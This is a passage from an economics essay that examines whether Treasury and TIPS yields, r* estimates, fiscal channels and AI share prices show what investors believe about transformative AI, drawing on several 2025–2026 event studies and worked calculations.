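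The test does not rule out the possibility that a lower chance of doom or bliss could account for the entire fall in TIPS yields, which are the real yields the argument is about. Investors may have lowered their inflation expectations at the same time, which would be enough to explain the change in the ratio. The ratio would also change if TIPS became harder to sell compared with ordinary Treasuries, whatever investors thought about AI.

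### From yields to beliefs

To infer investors' beliefs from the falls in yields, the paper uses a model much like the Ramsey rule, with an added annual chance of doom or bliss, and applies it to forward rates on TIPS that start ten years ahead. The average release lowered these rates by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates.

With θ at 2, this would happen if investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points, lowered their estimate of the annual chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points, or made smaller changes to both. Greater uncertainty about growth also lowers yields, but in this model it lowers forward rates more at longer horizons. The authors found almost no such pattern, so they concluded that uncertainty played little part.

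Andrews and Farboodi do not take these figures literally. Multiplied by 30 releases, the figures imply a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth, or 2.93 percentage points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome. They find changes of that size surprising. They also consider the model's assumptions implausible, especially that people can trade away all of their individual risks.

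The totals are hard to believe. A fall of 1.47 percentage points is more than half of the 2.5% growth that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected for the late 2040s. Investors' estimate of the annual chance of doom or bliss could fall by a total of 2.93 points only if it was at least that high in 2022 or rose again between releases. An annual chance of 2.93% comes to about 26% over a decade.

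Multiplying by 30 also exaggerates the totals, because it counts many trading days more than once. The figures for beliefs come from a simple average over the 30-day windows, without the regression that separates overlapping releases. Thirty windows of 60 trading days contain 1,800 daily changes in yields, but the whole period had only about 800 trading days.

The fall in yields is puzzling even for a single release. It is hard to see why investors would expect slower growth because a new model was better than forecasters had anticipated. The paper therefore discusses other explanations, including gains that go mainly to people who don't set bond prices, extra saving by the rich, and safer government finances. In each case, yields can fall while investors become more optimistic about growth.

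### Open and closed models

Comparing closed and open-weight models helps test whether concentrated gains explain the falls. Andrews and Farboodi's main list contains only closed models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open models, released between November 2022 and August 2025.

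Between 10 and 15 trading days after a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points below the general trend. After an open release, it was 11 to 15 points above the trend. The 30-year TIPS yield was 7 to 10 points below trend after closed releases and 7 to 9 points above it after open ones.

The difference in yield changes between the two kinds of release is the best supported of these results. For 30-year TIPS, it was 15 to 18 basis points, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.04, whereas the rise after open releases had p-values between 0.08 and 0.19. One reason is that Björkegren measures both changes against an estimated trend in yields. An error in the trend would shift both figures in the same direction and leave the difference between them much the same.

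When Björkegren combined all 47 models, the average effect was close to zero. This makes the implausible totals much less puzzling, because rises after open releases may have largely offset the falls after closed ones. Andrews and Farboodi's own check supports this. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around the releases that brought AGI closer, but the result was less significant.

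The difference between open and closed models fits the idea that investors care about who profits from AI. It may also arise because open models encourage many more firms to borrow and build their own AI systems. But the open models were also usually less capable, and many came from Chinese companies. Björkegren tested a model's capability, its distance from the best model of the day and, for open models, its country of origin, and found that none of these consistently explained the pattern.

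Björkegren also split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasts moved closer or further away, and found no meaningful difference in how the 30-year Treasury yield responded. That split mattered most in Andrews and Farboodi's results. The samples differ, so both findings could be correct. But researchers who split a few dozen events in several ways are likely to find one split that seems important by chance.

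### Leaks and other news

The early start of the decline is hard to explain. In Björkegren's estimates for closed models, the 10-year Treasury yield had fallen by 19.5 basis points by the fifteenth day after release, but 12.5 points of that came before release day. Some outsiders do see models before release. METR, which tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week early. But someone who knew about a powerful new model in advance would probably buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia before buying Treasury bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500 moved unusually, apart from brief periods early in the window. If investors were learning something important about AI, it is odd that they acted on it in the bond market but not in the stock market.

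Other news could also explain these movements in yields. GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when frightened investors were buying Treasuries. Three more releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, while the 10-year Treasury yield was falling from almost 5% to less than 4% as inflation cooled and the Federal Reserve began to signal rate cuts.

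Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the falls in yields could be a coincidence. Yields still fell around the releases that brought AGI closer when they left out any one, two or three dates, although some of these omissions made the result statistically insignificant. They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. Finally, they drew their comparison dates from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, or Treasury auctions. In the last two checks, the falls remained significant at long maturities. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but the controls are rough measures of what bond traders were thinking about.

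TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around the 17 releases that brought AGI closer, which points towards ordinary monetary policy as the explanation. An expected cut in interest rates would have a large effect on a two-year bond, while a change in beliefs about the 2040s should have little.

Shorter windows give better evidence, because they overlap less and leave less time for other news. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a newsletter article by three finance researchers, reports that the 10-year Treasury yield fell by 6.6 basis points in three-day windows around 17 releases, and by 9.0 over fifteen days. Most of the fall therefore came close to the release, as we would expect if the releases caused it. Christensen and Rudebusch also used three-day windows, and found that four estimates of r* fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around AI news. Both studies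 start from Andrews and Farboodi's work and use similar dates, so they are more a test of whether the window's width matters than a source of new evidence.

### Choosing the dates

With so few events, the choice of dates can affect the results. Andrews and Farboodi's July 2025 draft dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, while the 2026 version gives 15 May. For OpenAI's o1, the draft used the full release in December 2024, but the 2026 version uses the preview in September. The 2026 version also replaces the December 2024 date for Google's Gemini 2.0 with the release of the Flash version at the end of January 2025, and its main list leaves out DeepSeek, which the draft included.

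These choices are all defensible, since companies often announce a model weeks before most people can use it. Yields fell with both lists, which is reassuring. But the p-values don't account for the choice of list, so they understate the uncertainty in the results.

The effect of AI news on yields also depends on the period. On 15 October 2026, yields fell on what looked like bad news, as investors began to doubt that data centers would earn enough to cover their costs. If good AI news reliably lowered yields, bad news would raise them, or at least not lower them. The 10-year Treasury yield dropped by 9 basis points that day to 5.10%, despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation, according to *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026). Three weeks later, AI shares fell sharply again, but long yields barely moved (Brooks, 2026, *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals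 Fiscal Strain*). Both episodes concerned spending on data centers more than what AI can do, so they don't refute the earlier results, but they do show that investors' response depends on the kind of AI news.

### How the interpretation changed

The 2025 draft found that Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points around 15 releases in 2023 and 2024. Under the draft's economic model, the average release either cut the annual chance of doom or bliss by 0.132 percentage points or lowered expected growth. The draft concluded that new AI models "may have fueled pessimism" about how AI would affect growth.

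Andrews and Farboodi gave the version they published as a working paper in September 2025 a new title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, but kept a similar interpretation. A Marginal Revolution post shared the abstract that month and answered the title's question with "No".

Andrews and Farboodi's main finding is still that yields fall around releases, but they no longer treat the fall as a sign of lower expectations. That interpretation is hard to defend because, in the 2026 version's Metaculus split, yields fell mainly when AI was advancing faster than forecasters had expected. They now conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, and that they cannot tell from their data which explanation for the falling yields is right.

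### What the results mean for the yield argument

Low yields are evidence of disbelief only if investors who believed in transformative AI would probably have pushed yields higher. Suppose yields like today's have a 50% chance if investors largely ignore transformative AI, but only a 5% chance if investors think it fairly likely and the standard model is right. Today's yields would then be ten-to-one evidence for disbelief.

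Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the standard model is wrong about the direction, and that in that case today's yields would be equally likely whether or not investors believe in transformative AI. The chance of seeing these yields if investors do believe in it rises from 5% to 14%, and the odds in favor of disbelief fall to less than four to one. If the chance that the model is wrong is one in two, the odds fall to less than two to one. So even slight evidence that good AI news lowers yields weakens the argument considerably.

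The event studies most weaken the argument from low yields when it is used to rule out modest beliefs about AGI. A single release probably changes investors' views only slightly, and the response of yields to a slight change may be a poor guide to how they would respond if everyone became sure of 30% growth. The studies therefore do little to weaken the case against a confident, widely shared belief in an early boom.

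They also make it harder to treat rising yields as a sign that investors increasingly expect transformative AI. Under the standard model, that expectation could explain some of the 0.7-point rise in the 30-year real yield over the year to December 2026. But if good AI news lowers yields, AI's rapid progress reduced them over that year, and other factors must have raised them by more than 0.7 points.

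## Telling AI-driven yield changes from fiscal, monetary and term-premium changes

A bond yield can rise because of faster expected growth, larger government deficits, tighter monetary policy or investors' growing reluctance to hold long bonds. Economists try to identify the cause by splitting the yield into parts that respond to different kinds of news.

### The parts of a long yield

The yield on an ordinary Treasury is roughly

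yield = expected real short rates + expected inflation + term premium + default compensation − convenience yield

The first part is the average after-inflation return that investors expect on short-term loans over the life of the bond. The convenience yield is the return they give up because Treasuries are safe, easy to sell and useful as collateral. It is typically between 10 and 40 basis points, according to NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty*. A TIPS yield excludes expected inflation and the premium for inflation risk, but usually includes some compensation for thin trading.

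Investors can observe a bond's total yield but not its components. The 30-year yield of 5.42% on 2 December 2026 might have consisted of 2.0 percentage points of expected real short rates, 2.3 of expected inflation, 1.3 of term premium and 0.1 of default compensation, minus a convenience yield of 0.3. The total would be the same if expected real short rates were 3.0 points and the term premium were 0.3. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, the Ramsey rule implies that investors expect growth of 1% in the first case and 2% in the second.

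### How models estimate expected short rates

Term-structure models estimate expected short rates from past interest rates. A typical model summarizes all the yields on a given day with a few numbers, such as their general level and slope, and estimates how quickly each number usually returns to its average. It uses these estimates to forecast short rates for years ahead. If the forward rate for those years is higher than the forecast, the difference is the model's estimate of the term premium. The model also keeps the prices of different bonds consistent, so that nobody could make a riskless profit by trading between them.

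The results depend heavily on how quickly rates return to normal. Suppose the real short rate rises one point above its average, and the forward rate for five to ten years ahead rises by 0.8 points. If the gap between the short rate and its average usually shrinks by 3% a year, investors should expect short rates to be about 0.8 points above average in that period, so the term premium has not changed. If the gap shrinks by 10% a year, they should expect short rates to be only about 0.5 points above average, so the term premium has risen by 0.3 points.

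The data cover too short a period to show which speed is right. At 3% a year, closing half the gap takes 23 years, and TIPS have existed only since 1997. Some models add professional forecasts of interest rates to compensate, which helps if bond investors share the forecasters' expectations.

The asset manager PIMCO used such a split in May 2026 to judge whether borrowing by AI companies was pushing up yields. The 10-year Treasury yield had risen by about 51 basis points since the Iran conflict began at the end of February. PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* attributes 38 basis points of the rise to higher expected short rates and 13 to the term premium. It concludes that investors were mainly revising their forecasts of Federal Reserve policy. The 38 points include any change in expected inflation, so they do not measure expected real rates.

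Transformative AI would be especially difficult for these models. In the earlier example of a 10% chance of a boom, the rise in expected short rates in distant years almost cancels the fall in the term premium. A model estimated on data from decades without such a boom would probably show no change in either.

### The rise in r* since 2020

Christensen and Rudebusch used four term-structure models to estimate r* in the United States, defining it as the average real short rate that investors expect from five to ten years ahead. By September 2025, all four estimates had risen by about a percentage point or more from their lows of 2020 and 2021. The estimates consistently differ by about a percentage point, so they are a better guide to changes in r* than to its level.

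The long-run real short rate that forecasters in the Blue Chip survey expect also rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and 2025. A forecast of short rates contains no term premium, so the rise in r* is probably not just an error in separating expected short rates from the term premium.

To see what caused the rise, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in each estimate during three-day windows around different kinds of news. They used 52 dates with fiscal news, such as official cost estimates for new laws, surprise deals in Congress and election results. They also used 26 AI release dates, based on the list by Andrews and Farboodi. The table shows the changes in basis points from each estimate's low to 30 September 2025.

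| Data used in the model | Total rise in r* | Around fiscal news | Around AI releases | Around Fed meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasuries and TIPS | 96 | 17 | −27 | −31 |
| Both, plus inflation data and surveys | 147 | 34 | −35 | −39 |
| TIPS only | 123 | 18 | −26 | −16 |
| TIPS only, adjusted for thin trading | 100 | 21 | −23 | −6 |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise in estimated r* on average, and Federal Reserve meetings account for none of it. The estimates fell around AI releases. Ignoring the few days that belong to more than one kind of window, the estimates rose by a combined total of about 144 basis points, on average, over the days outside these windows. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

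Even the one-fifth share attributed to fiscal news is uncertain. They chose a broad list of fiscal dates, so they think their estimate is towards the upper end, and the average daily change in the fiscal windows does not differ significantly from zero. Fiscal news may also affect yields mostly through premiums. Their daily averages imply that the forward rate on TIPS for years five to ten rose a total of about 70 basis points in the fiscal windows from 2020, while the four estimates of r* for the same years rose an average of only 18 basis points. If that difference is real, deficits have had a larger effect on long yields than on r*.

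The study includes the Federal Reserve's meetings because Sebastian Hillenbrand found that almost the entire fall in long-term yields between 1989 and 2021 took place in three-day windows around them. Perhaps investors reconsider the long run mainly when the Federal Reserve publishes its own views. If so, AI news might affect yields at the next meeting instead of on release day. Christensen and Rudebusch found the same pattern in r* before 2020, but since then r* has drifted down around meetings while rising overall.

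### Why the rise cannot simply be credited to AI

Much of the rise came too early for AI to have caused it. The estimates climbed mostly between 2021 and 2023, and few investors had reason to think about generative AI before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late November 2022. Google searches for "artificial intelligence" in the United States were also low until then.

For the later years, the windows show that AI releases did not push r* up, but they are a weak test of whether AI raised it in other ways. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that investors may learn about AI gradually, from company earnings calls, rumors and seeing people use it. If such news had raised r* by 50 basis points between ChatGPT's launch and September 2025, spread evenly over trading days, the AI windows would contain only about 5 basis points of the rise, too little to detect, because they cover about a tenth of those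 days. But anyone who holds this view also has to explain why r* fell around the releases, when investors were presumably learning the most.

Christensen and Rudebusch list other weaknesses, including the short sample, the imprecise estimates of r* and the risk of choosing the wrong dates. Their sample also ends before the 0.7-point rise in the 30-year real yield over the year to December 2026, so AI may have contributed more to that rise than to the earlier one.

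Estimates of r* have also risen in many other countries, which suggests a cause that is not specific to American budgets. Christensen and Rudebusch mention weaker demand for Western assets as the world economy fragments, investment in clean energy, and investors' greater fear of inflation after the pandemic. Expected growth from AI would also be a global cause, but the international pattern does not distinguish it from these others.

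### How AI growth could make Treasuries safer

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron explain in The Two Cents how AI could also lower yields by improving the government's finances. The government's future primary surpluses (revenue minus non-interest spending) back its Treasuries. Faster productivity growth raises incomes and therefore tax revenue, but much of the government's spending barely responds. Medicare costs depend mainly on how many people turn 65, and Congress sets much of the remaining spending each year.

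Productivity growth has a large effect on the federal budget. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Kung and his co-authors apply the same sensitivities to faster growth over thirty years and find that an extra 0.1 points a year would raise the market value of federal debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%.

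The article's main figure is a fall in yields of about 70 basis points, which corresponds to a 4% gain if the debt's price rises by about 6% for each percentage point that yields fall. Its notes use 101 basis points for the same case, made up of 39 from lower expected inflation, 44 from a lower term premium and 17 from a higher convenience yield. Because these figures differ, the estimated size of the effect is only rough.

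With either figure, the fiscal explanation requires much smaller changes in beliefs than the standard model does. The average fall of 6.6 basis points in the 10-year yield around releases would require investors to raise their forecasts of annual growth by less than 0.01 points per release. In Andrews and Farboodi's standard model, investors would instead have to cut their forecasts by 0.049 points. Both the size and the direction of the change make the fiscal explanation more believable.

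The calculation still applies the Ramsey rule, however, so real interest rates rise one for one with growth in the long run, which cancels about half of the gain to bondholders. Safer government finances can lower yields only by reducing expected inflation and the premiums investors demand. Today these add up to a few percentage points at most, far less than 30% growth would add to the real rate. The fiscal channel could therefore explain why yields fall when investors expect AI to add a few tenths of a point to growth, but it could not keep yields at ordinary levels if investors were confident of explosive growth.

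Bondholders also gain only if the government keeps the extra money. Kung and his co-authors point out that Congress used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years by cutting taxes in 2001 and 2003. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* finds that much of the projected improvement relies on spending patterns that policymakers have not followed in the past. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* adds that AI could raise pension costs by lengthening lives, put people out of work, start an arms race, and shift income from wages to capital, which the government taxes more lightly.

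The primary deficits that the Congressional Budget Office projects over the next thirty years have a present value of $12.5 trillion, so the whole value of the debt comes from what happens after 2055. Kung and his co-authors set that later value so that the total matches current prices. This is reasonable for estimating how prices would change, but it means that investors are already assuming some large correction that nobody has announced.

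### Evidence from default swaps and corporate bonds

If good AI news makes US government debt safer, credit default swaps that insure against a US default should become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of five-year swaps of this kind behaved much as it did around randomly chosen dates, apart from some movements early in the window. The dollar, which might be expected to strengthen if US public finances improved, if anything fell slightly.

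Corporate bond yields do not fit the fiscal explanation well either. Around the releases that brought AGI forecasts closer, yields on investment-grade corporate bonds fell along with Treasury yields, and the spread between the two narrowed slightly, though not significantly. If the government had become safer and companies had not, Treasury yields should have fallen more than corporate yields, widening the spread. The Two Cents reports, however, that the spread widened very slightly for the safest companies.

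These tests are not decisive. A default swap pays out if the government misses a payment, but the fiscal channel works mainly through inflation and the term premium. A five-year swap also expires long before 2055. Good AI news may also make companies safer, which would keep corporate spreads from widening. Andrews and Farboodi found some support for this, since spreads widened significantly around the releases that pushed AGI forecasts back.

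The estimates of r* are a more serious problem for the fiscal explanation. Christensen and Rudebusch note that the fiscal channel affects premiums but not r*. Based on their daily averages, the forward rate on TIPS for years five to ten fell by a total of about 63 basis points in the AI windows, while the four estimates of r* fell by an average of 28. Safer public finances could explain the other 35 points, but something else must have lowered r*, unless the models misclassified a lower premium as lower expected rates.

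It is also unclear how much of the fall in yields reflects lower expected inflation. Kung and his co-authors attribute almost 40% of the fall in nominal yields to it. But the daily averages imply total falls of about 99 basis points for the 10-year Treasury and 97 for the 10-year TIPS, so inflation compensation, the gap between the two yields, hardly changed. Andrews and Farboodi, who use longer windows, find that inflation compensation did fall at the longest maturities around the better releases, but the fall was only marginally significant.

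### The dispute over r* at the Federal Reserve

Policymakers also disagree about the direction of AI's effect. Michael Barr expects AI to raise r* by increasing investment and reducing saving. Kevin Warsh, the current chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, have argued that AI is productive enough to hold down costs and inflation. Warsh has called it "structurally disinflationary". If so, the Federal Reserve could keep real rates lower for some time without the economy overheating. Christensen and Rudebusch interpret this as a claim that r* itself is lower.

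Both sides could be right about different periods, as Austan Goolsbee's comparison of 1995 with 1999 suggests. Warsh and Miran's argument is a good reason for lower rates while the extra output is unexpected, but it does not imply a lower r* once households expect faster growth and spend more as a result.

Market evidence on their argument is mixed. Short-term TIPS yields fell especially sharply around the better AI releases, which would make sense if investors expected the Federal Reserve to set lower rates for a few years. But under their argument, the Fed would do so because inflation was lower, and Andrews and Farboodi found that short-term inflation compensation rose slightly around these releases, though not significantly, and fell around the disappointing ones.

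The same policymakers disagree about how fiscal policy affects r*. Christopher Waller, a governor, warned in 2024 that large deficits would push it up, but Miran argued in September 2025 that recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pushing it down strongly.

Inflation has complicated Warsh's position since August 2026. At the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, he said that inflation was still too high and suggested that rates might have to rise (Rugaber, *Fed Chair Warsh signals rate hikes may be needed*, 2026). In the same speech, he asked whether AI was raising the rate at which America could grow without inflation (Washington Examiner, *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth*, 2026). The columnist Jonathan Levin objected that disinflation from AI was a long-run bet, while AI was clearly adding to inflation at the time (*Warsh's AI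 optimism may box him in at the Fed*, 2026).

By November many of Warsh's colleagues on the rate-setting committee were blaming data center construction for higher inflation. After inflation rose again in October, many of them signaled support for further rate increases, including one at the December meeting. On 16 November Warsh said that AI could keep growth well above its long-run average, but that it might cause widespread job losses or a steep fall in share prices. He did not mention inflation, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026).

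If data centers push up prices and the Federal Reserve raises rates in response, TIPS yields will rise, and an observer could easily mistake ordinary monetary tightening for a sign that investors expect AGI.

### Patterns that help identify the cause

The table shows what the standard theory predicts when each influence increases. The default swaps are on US government debt. Rows with the same letter have predicted patterns too similar to distinguish reliably using these prices.

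| Influence | TIPS yields | Forward real rates | Inflation compensation | Default swaps | Other countries' real yields | Shares | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI growth | Up | Up, most around the expected start of a boom | Flat or down | Flat or down | Up | Up or down | A |
| Extinction risk | Up | Up, most in the years of greatest risk | Flat | Flat | Up | Flat or down | A |
| Deficits | Up | Up, often most in distant years | Flat or up | Flat or up | Up a little | Up or down | B |
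| Monetary tightening | Up, most for short bonds | Up in the next few years, then flat | Down | Flat | Up a little | Down | None |
| Higher term premium | Up, most for long bonds | Up, most in distant years | Flat or up | Flat | Up if the cause is global | Down | B |
| Safe-asset demand | Down | Down | Down | Up in a crisis | Down in safe countries | Down in a crisis | None |

Shares could separate the two rows in group A only if they rose strongly, since a fall would fit either row.

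Default swaps should in principle help distinguish a rise in yields caused by deficits from one caused by a higher term premium, and in Britain they did. Slides by Lustig (2026) show that gilt yields rose during the speech announcing £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022, and that default swaps became more expensive. But Lustig notes that yields responded through a different channel in Britain than they do in the United States, where deficits can raise the term premium without making anyone expect a default.

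Groups A and B also overlap when investors have no idea when a boom might start, because forward rates then show no hump. AI may also raise the term premium directly, because the companies building data centers sell bonds that compete with Treasuries for buyers. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* thought this competition was keeping yields up after the 30-year Treasury yield had reached 5.31%, its highest since 2007. In May, PIMCO had found little sign of such an effect.

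Weaker demand for safe assets can also raise long yields, much as a higher term premium does. Acharya and Laarits (2026) studied the tariff shock and found signs that foreign investors were moving from long Treasuries into shorter ones and gold.

All these predictions assume that good AI news raises real rates. If AI mainly improves public finances, or makes wage earners want to save more, yields fall when investors become more optimistic about AI, and the first row looks much like the last. Default swaps might still help tell the two apart, since they should become cheaper if public finances improve and more expensive if investors are fleeing a crisis.

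The American 10-year TIPS yield rose by 1.6 percentage points between January 2023 and December 2026, and the forward rate for the following twenty years rose by about 2.0 points, from 1.5% to 3.5%. Monetary tightening alone does not explain this, because it would have raised near-term rates more than distant ones. Long-term British real yields also rose, so the cause is unlikely to be purely American. Growth from AI, extinction risk, worldwide deficits and a higher global term premium all remain possible explanations.

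A rise in forward real rates would be more informative if it were concentrated in one part of the 2030s and happened in several countries at once, while inflation compensation and default swap spreads stayed unchanged. Deficits and term premiums seldom affect rates for one group of years much more than for the years on either side.

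## High AI share prices beside ordinary bond yields

Judging by prices, share investors seem much more optimistic about AI than bond investors, though both read the same news. In early October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia was close to becoming the first company worth $6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on data centers and other capital goods in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Amazon now invests more than its business brings in. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the company's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion within a year.

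Meanwhile, the US government could borrow for ten years at 2.95% above inflation in early December, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). That yield is high by recent standards, and is ordinary only compared with the 10% or 20% that a confident belief in explosive growth would imply.

High AI share prices are compatible with ordinary bond yields because the two depend on different expectations. A long-term real yield depends on how rich the public expects to be, while Nvidia's share price depends on what its owners expect to receive. Suppose investors require a real return of 8% on Nvidia's shares and expect its payouts to grow by 3% a year. To be worth $6 trillion, Nvidia would then need to pay out $300 billion a year, about 1% of American GDP. It could earn that by taking business from other companies, even in an economy growing at 2% a year.

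### What a high share price can hide

In an appendix to their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called it "simply futile" to extract forecasts of AGI from share prices. Their main reason is that fear of extinction from unaligned AI would lower share prices, while hope for aligned AI might raise them.

Even if AI goes well, shareholders may not get the profits. OpenAI had capped the returns its investors could earn, and Chow and colleagues thought a government would probably try to nationalize a company that built transformative AI. The company might also be private, and then no share index would include it. Outsiders can sometimes get a share of a private company's profits through a listed one, but the effect is hard to detect in share prices. A commenter estimated that Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment in OpenAI could raise Microsoft's value by 60%. Another pointed out that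 the estimate counted a total spread over many years as an annual amount. When Microsoft confirmed the deal, its shares rose by about 1%, an ordinary daily movement.

Events that have little to do with world growth can also cause large moves in AI share prices. Nvidia gained more than $950 billion in market value in one day in November 2026 after Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, according to *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. In late October Alphabet lost $500 billion in a day, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum reports that its overall results had missed forecasts and that investors feared AI was taking business from Google's search engine. Neither event gave bond investors much reason to change their expectations of growth in the 2040s.

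### How growth can lower share prices

Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. A simple formula shows which effect wins. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, at a steady rate g forever, then

price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + π + θg − g)

The sum ρ + θg is the safe real rate from the Ramsey rule, and π is the equity premium. The table gives the price of an average share as a multiple of its current dividend, with ρ at 1% and π at 4%.

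| Growth | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| 5% | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 8% | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 30% | No finite price | 20 | 3 |

With θ at 2, a rise in growth from 2% to 5% adds three percentage points to dividend growth and six to the discount rate, so the average share loses 30% of its value. If investors became sure of 30% growth, it would lose 80%. With θ at 0.5, the discount rate rises by less than dividend growth, so prices go up. There is no price for 30% growth in this case because the calculation assumes that growth lasts forever. With θ at 1, the two effects cancel, so expected growth does not change the price.

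Chow and colleagues reverse this condition in both the appendix and the 2023 draft, saying that growth lowers share prices if θ is below 1. Their example has the right sign, though, since they note that the θ of about 10 implied by British mortgages would make share prices fall strongly on news of faster growth. The slopes in the forecast data ran from about 0.2 to 2, so they do not show which column of the table describes actual investors.

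Comparing AI shares with other shares, as several commenters proposed, removes much of the problem because the discount rate affects both, but it also removes the information about economic growth. If θ is 1 and AI companies' dividends will grow five points faster than other companies' for twenty years, AI shares should sell for 40 times dividends and other shares for 20. That ratio of two is the same whether the economy grows at 2% or 30%. A high relative price for AI shares is therefore good evidence that investors expect AI companies to do better than other companies, but little evidence of how fast they expect the whole economy to grow.

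There is also no way to observe what Nvidia would be worth in a world without AGI and compare that with its actual value. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Chow, Halperin and Mazlish appendix made this point when Nvidia was worth $400 billion, and it applies equally at fifteen times that value.

### Inferring growth from AI investment

Companies' spending might be easier to interpret than their share prices, because a company that builds too many data centers can go bankrupt. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this spending to work out how much more productive AI must have become for the companies to break even.

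They begin with the five largest spenders, the four above plus Oracle, which together invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and the companies were only replacing what they lost, they owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested about $2,452 billion, counting forecasts for 2026 and the paper's own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. In the model, companies want capital in proportion to productivity. So if productivity rises by a factor m, they build their capital up to m times its old level in the first year and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three:

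620 × (m − 0.75 + 0.75m) = 2,452

The answer is m = 2.7. AI has to become 2.7 times as productive, or the companies will lose money.

This factor is large, but AI started as only about 3% of the economy. If nothing further happens, it adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year over seven years. With θ at 1, an extra 0.8 points of growth for the four years left until 2030 adds only about 0.1 points to a 30-year yield. The largest investment boom in the technology industry's history would therefore be consistent with growth that a bond investor could easily overlook.

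Wachter and Wachter think further jumps are likely. They assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance in 2030. One more jump would bring AI's total contribution to GDP by 2030 to about 20%, and two would bring it to 58%. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than deriving it from investment data.

For the years after 2030 they use share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 index of large American companies sold for about 94 times its dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. They add an equity premium of 5% to the 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7%, subtract the dividend yield, and conclude that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year in real terms. A 4% chance each year of a jump that multiplies productivity by 2.7 would give the same average growth rate.

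The 7% figure is much less secure than the 2.7% figure. It falls to under 4% if investors require a premium of only 2%. It also leaves out share buybacks, another large source of payments to shareholders. Bloomberg reports that Nvidia had just announced the biggest buyback in history. If buybacks brought the total payout to 2.5% of share prices, the implied growth would be about 5%. The economy also would not grow at 7% soon, because it approaches that rate only as AI comes to dominate output. If no other boom follows the current one before 2031, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, or about 1% a year.

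The spending may be a mistake. Wachter and Wachter mention the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, which telecom companies built for customers who did not arrive in time. Each AI company may also be building for a market that only one can win. Wachter and Wachter partly address this by repeating their calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity still ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. But this shows only that every company's managers are optimistic. The four companies' latest plans for 2026 are already $30–50 billion above the figures in the paper, so the managers are still confident.

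### Why the safe rate hardly moves in their model

The Ramsey rule implies a high real interest rate for an economy growing at 7%. In the main result of Wachter and Wachter, however, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about three. The table shows both for an economy that AI already dominates. Risk aversion measures how strongly people dislike gambles. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

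| Risk aversion | Safe rate without AI | Safe rate with AI | Rise in safe rate | Rise in equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 5.85 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 0.53 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 3.10 | 3.18 | 0.08 | 3.59 |

The two rises add up to about 3.7 points in every row. The jumps raise average consumption growth by the same amount here, because the calculation counts only the immediate effect of each jump, a 93% rise in consumption. Faster growth therefore raises the return on the economy's total wealth one for one, as the Ramsey rule with θ at 1 would suggest. Risk aversion determines how that return is split between holders of safe bonds and people who bear risk.

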